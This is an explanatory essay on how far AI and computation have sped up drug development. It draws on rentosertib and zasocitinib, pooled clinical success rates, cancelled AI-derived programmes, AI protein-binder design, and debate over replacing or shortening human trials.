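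Nimbus designed zasocitinib with the software company Schrödinger, whose programs simulate the movements of the atoms in a molecule, a protein and the water around them. Researchers can use these simulations to estimate how much more tightly a molecule will bind if they change a few of its atoms. The calculations are based on physics and don't require training on known drugs, but they take a lot of computing time. Researchers can train a machine learning model on the simulated molecules and use it to make quick predictions for many other molecules.

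Takeda bought the drug in 2022, for $4 billion according to *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026). The table shows the main results in psoriasis. The Phase II results come from *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis*, those of the two Phase III trials against placebo from *Q&A* (Chovatiya, 2026), and the comparison with deucravacitinib from *EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026).

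| Trial | Share of patients with | Zasocitinib | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II, 259 patients | at least 75% improvement at week 12 | 67% (30 mg) | 6% (placebo) |
| Phase III, 693 patients | clear or almost clear scalp at week 16 | 77% | 7% (placebo) |
| Phase III, 1,108 patients | clear or almost clear scalp at week 16 | 74% | 13% (placebo) |
| Phase III, head-to-head | completely clear skin at week 16 | 36.5% | 13.9% (deucravacitinib) |

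For every four or five patients who took zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib, one more had completely clear skin. *JAK-STAT pathway-associated skin diseases* reports that 33% of Phase II patients on the highest dose had clear skin after 12 weeks. The Phase III rate was similar, at 36.5% after 16 weeks. Psoriasis is easier to study than IPF because doctors can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared.

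The head-to-head trial is also an unusual comparison of two ways to discover a drug. Bristol Myers Squibb found the starting point for its TYK2 drug by high-throughput screening, according to *Probing Allosteric Kinase Modulators as Next Game-Changers in Fighting Neurodegeneration*. Both companies then used the same small difference between TYK2 and most other kinases, a single amino acid that leaves room for a bulkier molecule. Zasocitinib worked better for the same disease and target, so the difference in results must come from the molecule or the dose.

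This is good evidence that computation can help to produce a better molecule, though one pair of drugs is not enough to establish a general advantage. Nimbus came second and could learn from what its rival published. The companies may also have balanced efficacy against side effects differently when choosing doses.

pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the date of the FDA decision. In early December 2026, neither zasocitinib nor rentosertib had FDA approval.

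### Where the years went

Rentosertib's history is well enough dated to show how long each step took.

| Step | Period | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and the molecule | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 | 21% |
| Preparing for human trials | February to November 2021 | 9 | 11% |
| First human dose and Phase I | November 2021 to June 2023 | 19 | 22% |
| Phase IIa in China | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 | 16% |
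| From the last Phase IIa patient to Phase III | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 | 29% |
| Total so far | | 85 | |

About 68% of the time came after the first human dose. The longest step was the gap between the two trials in patients, which took seven months longer than finding the target and designing the molecule combined. During that gap, Insilico analysed the results, talked to regulators and ran a parallel Phase IIa trial in the United States, which *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes as planned for 60 patients. Better molecule design would not have shortened any of this work.

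The drug also has most of Phase III ahead of it. If Phase III takes 38.0 months and the regulatory review takes 16.2, the averages from Sertkaya and Berger, approval would come in about March 2031. The whole process would take 139 months, with only 19% of that time before the first human dose.

Computation probably saved time. Insilico estimates that the usual approach takes two and a half to four years to reach a candidate, which would mean the company got there 12 to 30 months sooner. Without that saving, the whole process would take 151 to 169 months, so the software would have shortened it by 8% to 18%. Even if the software had produced the molecule instantly, the company would have saved only another 18 months. A year or two is valuable to people with a disease that often kills within three years, but it would barely change how many rounds of trials fit into two decades.

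Zasocitinib is much closer to the end of its development.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Researchers publish mouse results for an earlier Nimbus compound |
| August 2021 | Phase II begins |
| 2022 | Takeda buys the drug |
| June 2026 | Takeda announces that it beat deucravacitinib |
| September 2026 | The FDA has begun its review |
| March 2027 | FDA decision due |

The period from the start of Phase II to the expected decision is 67 months. Its share of the total development time depends on how long Nimbus worked on the drug before giving it to people. If that took 31.2 months, the average preclinical stage in Sertkaya and Berger's data, the share is 68%. If it took seven years, the top of Owl Posting's range, the share is 44%. Both figures leave out Phase I, so they slightly understate the share of time spent on human testing.

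Waiting for the drug to work took up little of this time. Patients reached the main measurement after 12 weeks in Phase II and 16 weeks in Phase III, together about 10% of the 67 months. The rest went to tasks such as finding patients, preparing the next trial, following patients for longer to check safety, and review, so a drug whose effects can be measured quickly can still take years to develop.

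Even a very effective molecule may need large trials. Researchers need only about 72 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 36.5% and 13.9%, but Takeda's Phase III programme included nearly 3,000 people. The extra patients help reveal uncommon side effects.

Each new disease also needs its own trials, even when the molecule is the same. Takeda is running Phase III trials in psoriatic arthritis, a joint disease linked to psoriasis, and Phase II trials in several other conditions. The Phase II trial in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, should finish in August 2027, more than four years after Takeda bought the drug.

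### Are these drugs AI-discovered?

Insilico has described rentosertib as the first case in which a target and drug "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence" showed promise in a Phase IIa trial. Insilico Medicine's later *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) more modestly calls the drug "AI-empowered". Zasocitinib sometimes gets a similar label, such as "AI-designed" in *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*. Considering each step separately makes the disagreement easier to follow.

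| Step | Rentosertib | Zasocitinib |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Software ranked TNIK first after people had set the filters | People chose TYK2 because of its known role in disease |
| Design of the molecule | Generative models, within limits set by chemists | Physics-based simulation and machine learning, guided by chemists |
| Choice of the final candidate | Laboratory and animal tests | Laboratory and animal tests |
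| Evidence that it works | One small trial, with a result that could be chance | Several large trials |

The case for calling rentosertib AI-discovered is that software picked TNIK from many possible genes and proposed new molecules to block it. Drug discovery always builds on earlier work, and chemists are credited with discovering drugs even when others studied the target first.

The software clearly made a substantial contribution, but "entirely" is an exaggeration because people had already done much of the work. PandaOmics used published literature that already linked TNIK to several processes involved in scarring. Other researchers later found that an older TNIK blocker reduced liver scarring in mice, which suggests that people might have reached the same idea without Insilico's software. Chemistry42 started from published crystal structures, and chemists specified which pocket its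 molecules should fill.

Insilico faced similar criticism over an earlier project, in which a generative model designed molecules to block a kinase called DDR1. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports complaints that the project relied on extensive prior knowledge of the target and that its widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model. The second complaint matters less when a company uses the same software for many drugs. Insilico has used its platforms for 22 candidates, so attributing all of the development time to one of them would be misleading.

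Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug depends on whether physics-based simulation counts as AI. Such simulations are older than today's generative models, and they calculate forces between atoms instead of learning patterns from examples. "Computer-designed" is a safer description because it still credits software with the molecule's design without suggesting that an AI system worked out how to treat psoriasis.

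Zasocitinib's success supports the claim that computation can produce a better molecule when the target is already known. It isn't evidence that software can find good targets. Finding good targets would matter more for the success rate, because drugs fail most often for lack of efficacy.

Rentosertib tests that ability more directly, but even a clear Phase III result would be hard to interpret. The molecule blocks TNIK more strongly than it blocks other kinases, but Ren and colleagues found that it also blocks several others involved in scarring, including a receptor for one of the main signals that cause it. Blocking TNIK may therefore be only part of the reason if patients improve, and a lack of improvement could just mean that the dose was too low.

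A single success would also be weak statistical evidence that the software helps. About 58% of drugs that enter Phase III succeed there. If drugs with software-chosen targets succeeded 75% of the time, one success would be only 1.3 times as likely as if the software made no difference.

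## AI-derived drugs as a group: success rates and cancelled programmes

One or two drugs are too few to show whether software improves a drug's chances, so several research teams have pooled trial results for AI-derived drugs. These drugs have done better than average in Phase I and about average in Phase II, where results are still scarce. The supply of candidates has also kept growing. Within a day or two, general-purpose AI models can now design proteins that bind to a chosen target, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a human trial.

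### More candidates, fewer new targets

Shaywitz reports that the number of drugs in development nearly doubled in the decade to 2024, but companies took up fewer new targets. According to slides from the consultancy Lumanity (2026), the number of new targets entering the pipeline fell from about 100 a year a decade ago to 30 in 2024. FDA approvals rose from an average of 42 a year in 2016–2018 to 50 in 2023–2025. Approvals may still rise further, because most of the added candidates have not had time to reach approval. But candidates that share a target tend to fail together, as the IGF-1R cancer drugs did.

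AI-derived drugs are a small part of this growth. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an analysis by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. The count was not limited to cancer drugs. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) compares it with a tracker's estimate of 173 programmes, up from about two dozen in late 2023. The figure of two dozen probably includes only drugs with Phase I results, because an earlier study had already found 75 AI-derived drugs that had entered trials, 24 of them with such results. The increase since then is probably closer to 50% than to sevenfold.

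If the 117 drugs win approval at the industry's 2011 to 2020 rate of 7.9%, they will yield about nine new medicines over many years. The FDA approves about 50 every year, so even a doubled success rate would barely change the total number of approvals.

### Proteins that bind on request

Much of the recent progress is in designing small proteins that bind to a target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models doing this with reasoning and ordinary computer code. GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes for five targets, then specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each target.

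The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so differences in laboratory method may explain some of the gap. OpenAI's models did much better when they started from proteins that already bound. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound.

In an Anthropic study, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Claude models installed and ran open-source programs to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. People chose the targets and wrote a guide of about 16,000 words, but made no design decisions. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and the models found binders for 14 of 15 targets. For one target, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 entries in an earlier open competition.

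The computing budget for a campaign against 14 targets was $50,000, or about $3,600 per target, not counting laboratory work. Phase I costs an average of $7.1 million per candidate, roughly 2,000 times as much. This comparison understates the cost of finding a candidate, because a protein that binds is still a long way from being one. Researchers must also test whether it changes what the target does, how long it lasts in the body and whether the immune system attacks it. But cheap binders make it even less likely that a shortage of molecules will hold back a company that already knows its target.

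### Phase I and Phase II results so far

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review, reports that 21 of the 24 of these drugs with a Phase I result succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 with a Phase II result.

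The IQVIA Institute compared AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. It checked that AI had been involved, which made the sample small. Roland gives the AI-enabled programmes' Phase I success rate over the most recent three years as 75%, well above the comparison group's.

| Study | Drugs covered | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
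| Jayatunga and colleagues | 75 from AI companies, in trials since 2015 | 21 of 24 succeeded | 4 of 10 succeeded |
| IQVIA Institute | AI-enabled programmes at small companies | 75% succeeded | about the same as similar companies |
| Haque and colleagues | 117 from 63 companies, to December 2025 | 60 finished | 8 finished |

The last row counts drugs that finished a phase, whether or not they succeeded. Only 8 of 117 had finished Phase II, but most of the others were still in earlier trials or waiting for the next one, and had not failed. Haque and colleagues found fewer drugs past Phase II than Jayatunga and colleagues had about two years earlier, so the teams must have used different definitions of an AI-derived drug or of a finished phase.

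The high Phase I success rate could mean that software is good at designing molecules the body tolerates, as Jayatunga and colleagues argue. The results support a real difference from the industry average of 52%, since 21 successes in 24 give a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. But the drugs may also have been easier cases. The sample included old drugs that software had matched to new diseases, and an old drug's safety is often known before the trial starts. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues for the view that most AI-derived programmes rely on established biology and lower-risk chemistry. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, and companies announce good news more readily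 than bad.

IQVIA's comparison avoids some of these problems, since the small companies in both groups have similar reasons to talk up their results. But it apparently did not match programmes by disease or by how well researchers already understood the target. Most of the AI-enabled programmes used software to design a molecule for a known target, and working on a known target should make Phase I easier with or without AI.

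The investment data firm PitchBook, quoted in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, suggests a third reason, that the Phase I results may reflect better choice of targets. This is the least likely explanation, because a drug can easily pass Phase I even if its target protein has nothing to do with the disease.

### How little ten results can settle

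Four successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%, so the data are compatible both with no improvement on the industry's Phase II success rate of 28.9% and with a doubling of it. If AI-derived drugs had exactly the industry's rate, a group of ten would have at least four successes about 32% of the time. If their true rate were twice the industry's, a group of ten would have four or fewer about 21% of the time.

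Commentators also disagree about what counts as an average success rate. Jayatunga and colleagues consider 40% comparable to the historical rate, while PitchBook calls it an improvement on 29%. A 40% rate would be poor compared with 58.3%, the higher of Wong and colleagues' two estimates.

Researchers would need about 140 Phase II results to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 28.9% to 40%. The 117 drugs that Haque and colleagues counted would be too few even if all of them produced Phase II results.

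The IQVIA data are evidence against the idea that software only helps weak candidates through Phase I. If it did, more of them should fail in Phase II, and Roland points out that the Phase II success rate did not drop. But the sample is small, so a moderate drop could easily go unnoticed. Success rates for the whole industry did not change between 2024 and 2025, which is unsurprising because AI-derived drugs make up so little of it.

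### What a better Phase I rate is worth

The table applies the improvement in Phase I to the industry's success rates for 2011 to 2020 and the trial costs from Sertkaya and colleagues, on the assumption that the improvement is real and nothing else changes.

| Phase I success rate | Likelihood of approval | Phase I entries per approval | Phase II entries per approval | Trial spending per approval |
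|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (industry average) | 7.9% | 12.7 | 6.6 | $402 million |
| 75% (IQVIA) | 11.4% | 8.8 | 6.6 | $375 million |
| 87.5% (Jayatunga and colleagues) | 13.2% | 7.6 | 6.6 | $366 million |

The likelihood of approval rises by 44% or 68%, but a fixed budget for human trials produces only 7% or 10% more drugs. A company must still put 6.6 candidates through Phase II for each approval, and most of the money goes to Phases II and III. The saving is larger when preclinical work is included, because the company also needs to prepare fewer candidates. The cost per approval then falls from about $620 million to $530 million or $500 million.

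These savings are useful, and a safer molecule also lets researchers test on the first attempt whether its target matters, a benefit the table leaves out. If a drug fails in Phase I because it is toxic, they don't find this out, and they may need years to bring another molecule to the same point.

More optimistic forecasts assume that Phase II improves too. PitchBook expects the likelihood of approval to rise from about 8% to 18%. Santoro (2026), in an essay on AI investment, cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate of a rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. Success rates of 87.5% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, with average results afterwards, give an 18% likelihood of approval. The 40% rate is based on only ten drugs, four of which succeeded, and without the improvement in Phase II the likelihood of approval is 13%.

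### Why companies dropped AI-derived drugs

The cancelled programmes give some idea of what software has not yet fixed. A programme can be cancelled because the biological idea was wrong, the molecule was poor, or the company no longer wanted to pay for it. There is often too little evidence to be sure which.

| Drug | Disease | Last trial | What probably failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | eczema | Phase IIa | biology |
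| REC-994, Recursion | malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase II | biology |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Phase Ib | biology |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | cancer | Phase I | safety, from the molecule or the target |
| EXS21546, Exscientia | cancer | early trial with an existing drug | biology and molecule |
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase I | unclear |
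| EXS4318, Exscientia and Bristol Myers Squibb | immune disease | Phase I | business, officially |

BEN-2293 is probably the clearest biological failure. BenevolentAI's software proposed the target, a family of receptors for nerve growth signals, by linking facts from many sources in a network. The company then made an ointment that blocks these receptors. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, the drug was safe but relieved neither itching nor inflammation, according to IntuitionLabs. Too little of it may have reached the right layer of the skin, in which case the target could still be sound. Within weeks, the company announced up to 180 job cuts.

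Recursion's REC-994 looked better at first. In its Phase II trial, the malformations shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. But Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes the drug as safe with little evidence of benefit, and Santoro writes that the signal did not hold up. Recursion dropped REC-994 and two other drugs in May 2025. Money was one reason, since the company was trimming its pipeline after buying its rival Exscientia, but it would probably have kept REC-994 if the result had been convincing.

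*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists Verge Genomics' ALS drug among the field's main setbacks. The company measured a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood, expecting the level to fall, but it rose. This early result spared the company the cost of a large trial.

SGR-2921 failed for a different reason. Schrödinger stopped the drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment in a Phase I trial. The drug blocks CDC7, an enzyme that cells need to copy their DNA, so the harm may have come from blocking CDC7 in healthy cells or from some other effect of the molecule. Schrödinger's software also helped to design zasocitinib, which succeeded in Phase III, so simulations that predict how tightly a molecule binds are evidently useful. However, they do not predict what blocking a protein will do to a patient.

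Exscientia's drugs are harder to classify. DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than 12 months of exploratory research instead of the usual four and a half years. Sumitomo dropped it in January 2022, saying it had not met the study's criteria. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that its safety profile was good, so toxicity was probably not the reason. Exscientia's chief executive said the company had only designed the molecule and Sumitomo had made the clinical decisions.

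Exscientia concluded in 2023 that it would struggle to find a dose of EXS21546 that was both effective and safe. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's failures, says the decision followed a competitor's data suggesting that drugs of this type did not work very well. Both accounts can be true, because a weak target requires higher doses. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped EXS4318 in October 2025 as part of a $1.5 billion cost-cutting programme. Companies rarely cut their most promising drugs first, so saving money may not have been the only reason.

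This list is not a fair sample, because failures at well-known companies get the most attention. Several AI-derived drugs are still doing well. Generate:Biomedicines is testing an antibody for severe asthma in two Phase III trials with about 1,600 patients, and Recursion's REC-4881 reduced bowel growths by a median of 43% in 12 patients with an inherited disease, though the trial had no control group. But none of the reasons given for the cancelled programmes was that the molecule failed to bind its target, and binding is where software has improved most.

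### Ligands and drugs

Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 estimate of how much clinical success rates matter, led a larger group that published a Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026, also titled *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. It calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited", according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). Scannell and Shaywitz are among its authors, so it is not independent of the earlier arguments about predictive validity.

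Bender and colleagues modelled the effect of improving speed, cost or the chance of success by the same amount at different points in development. Improving the chance of clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the largest effect, which agrees with the calculations from the industry's failure rates and trial costs. Shaywitz compares the field's concentration on earlier steps to searching for lost keys under a streetlight. Researchers work on finding molecules because they have plenty of labelled data for that step.

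The model compares improvements of equal size, but they may not be equally hard to achieve. If software can cut the cost of discovery by 80% but raise Phase II success by only one percentage point, discovery may still be the sensible place to use it. With the earlier cost figures, the 80% cut in preclinical spending saves about $176 million per approval, while the extra point in Phase II saves about $14 million in trial and preclinical spending. But savings on discovery can't exceed its current cost, so any gains beyond that have to come from trials.

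The paper draws a central distinction between ligands, which are molecules that bind to a target, and drugs. Public databases hold more than a million ligands with known biological activity, but only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market. Binding is only one requirement for a drug, as Insilico found with its first TNIK molecules, and improving one property often makes another worse. OpenAI and Anthropic are counting ligands when they report how many designs bound.

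More data would not automatically close the gap. The same compound can give different results in another cell type, at another dose or in another laboratory, so pooling measurements can mislead. In one example from the paper's supplement, researchers looked for structures typical of bitter compounds, and the highest-ranked ones were parts of sugar rings. Many of the bitter compounds were natural products, which often carry sugars, so the result mainly reflected which compounds were in the collection. Most chemists would spot this mistake but would have more trouble spotting a similar one in data on liver toxicity.

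Bender and colleagues also want researchers to test models in real projects. Two models can have the same overall accuracy when one is good at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other is good at rejecting toxic ones. A team with thousands of untested compounds needs the first, and a team about to start a trial needs the second. Bender and colleagues recommend starting from the decision a team has to make, checking that a laboratory measurement predicts the result in patients, and only then collecting large amounts of data. The advice is sound but slow to follow, because the check requires results from patients.

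### A different molecule for every patient

The most notable exception is intismeran autogene, a cancer therapy from Moderna and Merck. Doctors take a sample of the patient's tumour, and software picks out mutations that the immune system is likely to recognise. Moderna then makes messenger RNA that encodes protein fragments with those mutations, much as its Covid-19 vaccine encodes the spike protein. Patients also receive Merck's existing drug Keytruda.

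The Phase III trial met its goals in 2026, according to the Merck announcement linked by Primack and Rychlewski. Patients who got the combination went longer without the cancer returning or spreading to distant parts of the body. *New in Oncology* (sagelyhealth, 2026) had described a benefit lasting five years in patients whose melanoma had been surgically removed. Primack and Rychlewski see this more as decision-making for individual patients than as drug development, which is fair, but choosing targets is the step that has gone wrong for many other drugs.

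The therapy is also an exception to the usual rule that a company cannot change its molecule once human trials begin. Each patient receives a different molecule, so the trial tested the method for producing them. If regulators approve the therapy, software can keep proposing molecules for new patients without a separate trial for each. This is possible because the molecules differ only in the fragments they encode and should carry similar risks, whereas two ordinary drugs for different targets have much less in common.

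No one knows how much the software contributed, because the comparison group received Keytruda without the vaccine. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would have to compare the vaccine with one whose targets were chosen by a simpler rule.

### Today's results test yesterday's tools

Supporters of AI drug discovery reasonably reply that the Phase II figures reflect old software. Rentosertib took five years from the search for a target to the end of Phase IIa. Using the average stage lengths from Sertkaya and Berger, a drug takes 93 months from the start of preclinical work to the end of Phase II, so a result from late 2026 would reflect tools from early 2019.

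The tools have changed a great deal since then. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early attempts to design binding proteins required researchers to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds. General-purpose models can now run the whole process. A 40% success rate among ten older drugs is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what current AI can do.

The reply is stronger for molecules than for targets. Most of the measured progress is in binding, and a protein that binds more tightly to the wrong target will still fail in Phase II. Newer models may also be better at choosing targets, for example by combining genetic studies with the published literature, but hardly any drugs for targets chosen this way have Phase II results. The high Phase I success rate also comes from drugs designed with older software. It could fall even as the tools improve, if companies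 use them to attempt harder targets.

Some of the best-funded work has no clinical results. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of the Google DeepMind team behind the protein-structure program AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but by the middle of the year it had not named a drug candidate or given one to a patient. A molecule whose design starts in December 2026 would finish Phase II around the end of 2031 at rentosertib's pace, or in September 2034 at the average pace.

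## Proposals to shorten or replace human trials

The estimate that a molecule designed today will finish Phase II in 2031 or later is based on trials staying as slow as they are now. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants regulators to prepare to accept computer predictions instead of some tests. Ruxandra Teslo and Daphne Koller reply that much of the missing knowledge can come only from patients. The FDA has loosened several requirements, though most of the changes do not depend on AI.

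### Would better drugs overload the regulators?

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, with larger benefits and fewer side effects. Candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe. Amodei attributes this partly to the assumption that most candidates don't work and that many are unsafe. Without reform, he writes, AI will "jam or overload" the system.

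Amodei had made the same argument earlier on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where he said that the current rules suited an era of "drugs that barely work". Teslo quotes him as predicting there that trials would take about a year. In the published transcript, however, Patel offers the one-year figure as a supposition, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast".

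If there were far more drug candidates, most would probably be held up well before they reached the regulator, because companies can't afford to test most of them in people. If companies could predict perfectly which candidates would succeed, the same trial budget would yield about 3.4 times as many drugs, or roughly 170 approvals a year instead of 50. The FDA could not review that many with its present staff, but it could hire more reviewers, as it did in the 1990s. Amodei's warning is more convincing about the trials themselves, which take up most of the seven to eight years.

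In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei says he does not think intelligence alone can remove the delay in drug development, because cells and animals develop at a fixed speed and researchers often have to run experiments one after another. A project such as curing cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that greater intelligence cannot reduce. But he expects AI to find ways around such limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He and his critics disagree mainly about how much of today's delay is unavoidable.

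### What computer predictions could save

Amodei asks regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept that a computational method works. Companies could then use the method as soon as it met that standard, instead of running unnecessary tests for years until the rules changed. The methods he lists concern dose selection, toxicity, control groups and surrogate endpoints.

To choose a dose, researchers combine a model of how much drug is in the body over time (pharmacokinetics) with a model of what that amount does (pharmacodynamics). Suppose the body removes half of a drug every 12 hours. In a simple model, a patient who takes 60 mg once a day will eventually have between 20 and 80 mg in the body, while one who takes 30 mg twice a day will have between 30 and 60 mg. The average amount is the same on both schedules. Researchers need data from patients to find out whether the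 higher peak or the steadier level works better for a given disease.

Rentosertib's Phase IIa trial split 71 patients between three dosing schedules and a placebo. If a model had reliably picked the best schedule in advance, researchers could have used two groups of about 35. The 95% range for that schedule's benefit of 119 mL in lung capacity would then have been roughly 30 to 210 mL instead of −10 to 250 mL, and so would have excluded zero. But part of the 119 mL may have been luck, and researchers would have learned nothing about the other schedules.

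Some programs predict toxicity by analyzing compounds already known to be toxic or safe and identifying which chemical structures tend to cause harm. Others simulate a process in the body. For example, they calculate how a heart cell's electrical activity changes when a drug blocks one of its currents. Regulators already accept computed predictions on one narrow question, whether an impurity in a drug is likely to damage DNA. Under an international guideline from 2014, companies can use two complementary programs to assess this instead of a laboratory test.

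Companies normally have to test a candidate in two animal species before giving it to people. Replacing those tests would save animals and some money, but not much of the total development time. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to a 2026 essay by Koller, estimates that AI could remove 1.2 to 3 months of the 12 that companies spend preparing a chosen molecule for human trials. A program that predicted harm in people better than animal tests do would help more, because fewer candidates would fail in Phase I. But there is little data for training such a program, because candidates that harmed animals rarely reached people.

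A synthetic control arm replaces some or all of the patients on placebo with data about other patients. Researchers select or weight records from earlier trials or hospitals so that the patients in them resemble those on the drug in age, disease severity and other recorded characteristics. If researchers knew from these records exactly how patients would do without the drug, a trial would need only a quarter as many people. Not enrolling a control group would halve the number, and removing the random error in that group's results would halve it again. Rentosertib's Phase III trial could then enrol 80 people instead of 320.

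Comparing treated patients with earlier ones can mislead if the two groups differ in some way that affects the outcome. In RECOVERY, the British trial of Covid-19 treatments, dexamethasone lowered the death rate by 2.8 percentage points. Suppose researchers had instead used earlier patients as the comparison group, and that the share on ventilators was ten percentage points higher in that group and the share on oxygen alone ten points lower. That difference alone would have raised the comparison group's death rate by about 1.5 points. Researchers can correct for ventilation because hospitals record it, but they cannot correct for unrecorded differences, and enrolling more patients does not reduce this kind of error.

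A safer way to use the same data is to keep the random assignment and have a model predict, from each patient's condition at the start, how that patient would do without the drug. Researchers adjust the results for these predictions, which removes some of the variation between patients. If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is *r*, the trial needs only 1 − *r*² times as many patients. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, which would save about $8 million in an average pivotal trial. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022. This approach saves less than a fully synthetic control arm, but a bad model makes the trial less efficient without biasing the result.

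Surrogate endpoints could save the most time, because they are the only proposal on the list that shortens the wait for results in a slow disease. Amodei considers them particularly important for ageing and for diseases such as Alzheimer's. AI could search large sets of patient records for early changes that predict later decline. Researchers would still have to show that a drug that improves the early measurement also improves the later outcome. Regulators require far more validation than companies do, and Shaywitz, who worked on such measurements at Merck nearly two decades ago, recalls that even a company needed a great deal before it would change or stop its own programme because of one.

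### Data that only patients can supply

Teslo argues that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial, so even a company that is almost certain its drug works would not get a faster trial as a result. She also doubts that companies will be that certain soon. Most AI systems in drug development learn from experiments in laboratory dishes and animals, which represent human disease imperfectly. Better predictions require more data from people, which come from trials.

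Teslo distinguishes trials that validate a drug from trials that teach researchers something. Phase III trials are mainly for validation. Early trials are smaller and quicker, and researchers can use them to learn how a drug and a disease behave in the body, as they did with CAR-T therapy. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Teslo wants more and faster early trials, while Amodei wants trials to require less. Both want better surrogate endpoints. Transformer notes that this plan is circular, since AI could help validate the measurements that make trials faster but would have to learn from trials that run at today's pace.

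The need for trial data to validate surrogate measures slows progress but doesn't prevent it. Researchers validated bone density as a surrogate for fractures using records from old trials, in a project that took 12 years. Faster analysis would not have shortened it much, but requiring companies to share old trial data might have.

Teslo's main proposal is to copy Australia's system for early trials. In Australia, an ethics committee with scientific expertise reviews most of these trials, and the researchers only have to notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review a Phase I trial before it starts. Australian sites can begin dosing about twice as fast, according to Teslo's informal interviews with industry leaders. The FDA's review takes only 30 days, so most of that difference probably comes from preparing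 the application.

Insilico first gave rentosertib to volunteers in Australia, nine months after choosing the molecule. If the preparation would have taken 18 months elsewhere, Australia's system saved nine months, or around 6% of a development lasting about 12 years. The proposal would help research that depends on repeated small trials more than it would speed the approval of any particular drug. If each trial takes 12 months, researchers can fit 8 rounds into 20 years with 18 months of preparation per trial, and 11 rounds with nine months.

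Koller, the machine learning researcher who founded insitro, is more concerned about what AI systems learn from. According to insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, she argues in her essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands* that the bottleneck is understanding disease and that the field is building "better keys" for the "wrong locks". In Shaywitz's account, she argues that AI improves quickly where feedback is fast, accurate and cheap, as in computer code, but slowly where success is measured by whether patients get better.

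Much of the biology is also unmeasured. According to the companion to Koller's essay, humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred cell types. Switching off each gene in each cell type would take around ten million experiments, and varying the dose or the disease would take more. Researchers have tried about 10,000 such changes in fewer than a hundred kinds of cell, nearly all of them laboratory lines. Animals cannot supply the missing data for every disease. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes that occur in patients. Koller thinks a model of one part of biology can be enough to find a drug, so researchers do not need a complete map. But with so much unmeasured, computer models are unlikely to soon replace trials for the diseases where trials are slowest.

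The companion also estimates how much time AI could save between choosing a molecule and launching the drug.

| Part of the timeline | Months | Months AI could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Treating patients and following them | 54 | 0 |
| Running the trials (sites, recruitment, data) | 26 | 10.4 to 15.6 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | 0 |
| Preparing for human trials | 12 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Total | 108 | 11.6 to 18.6 |

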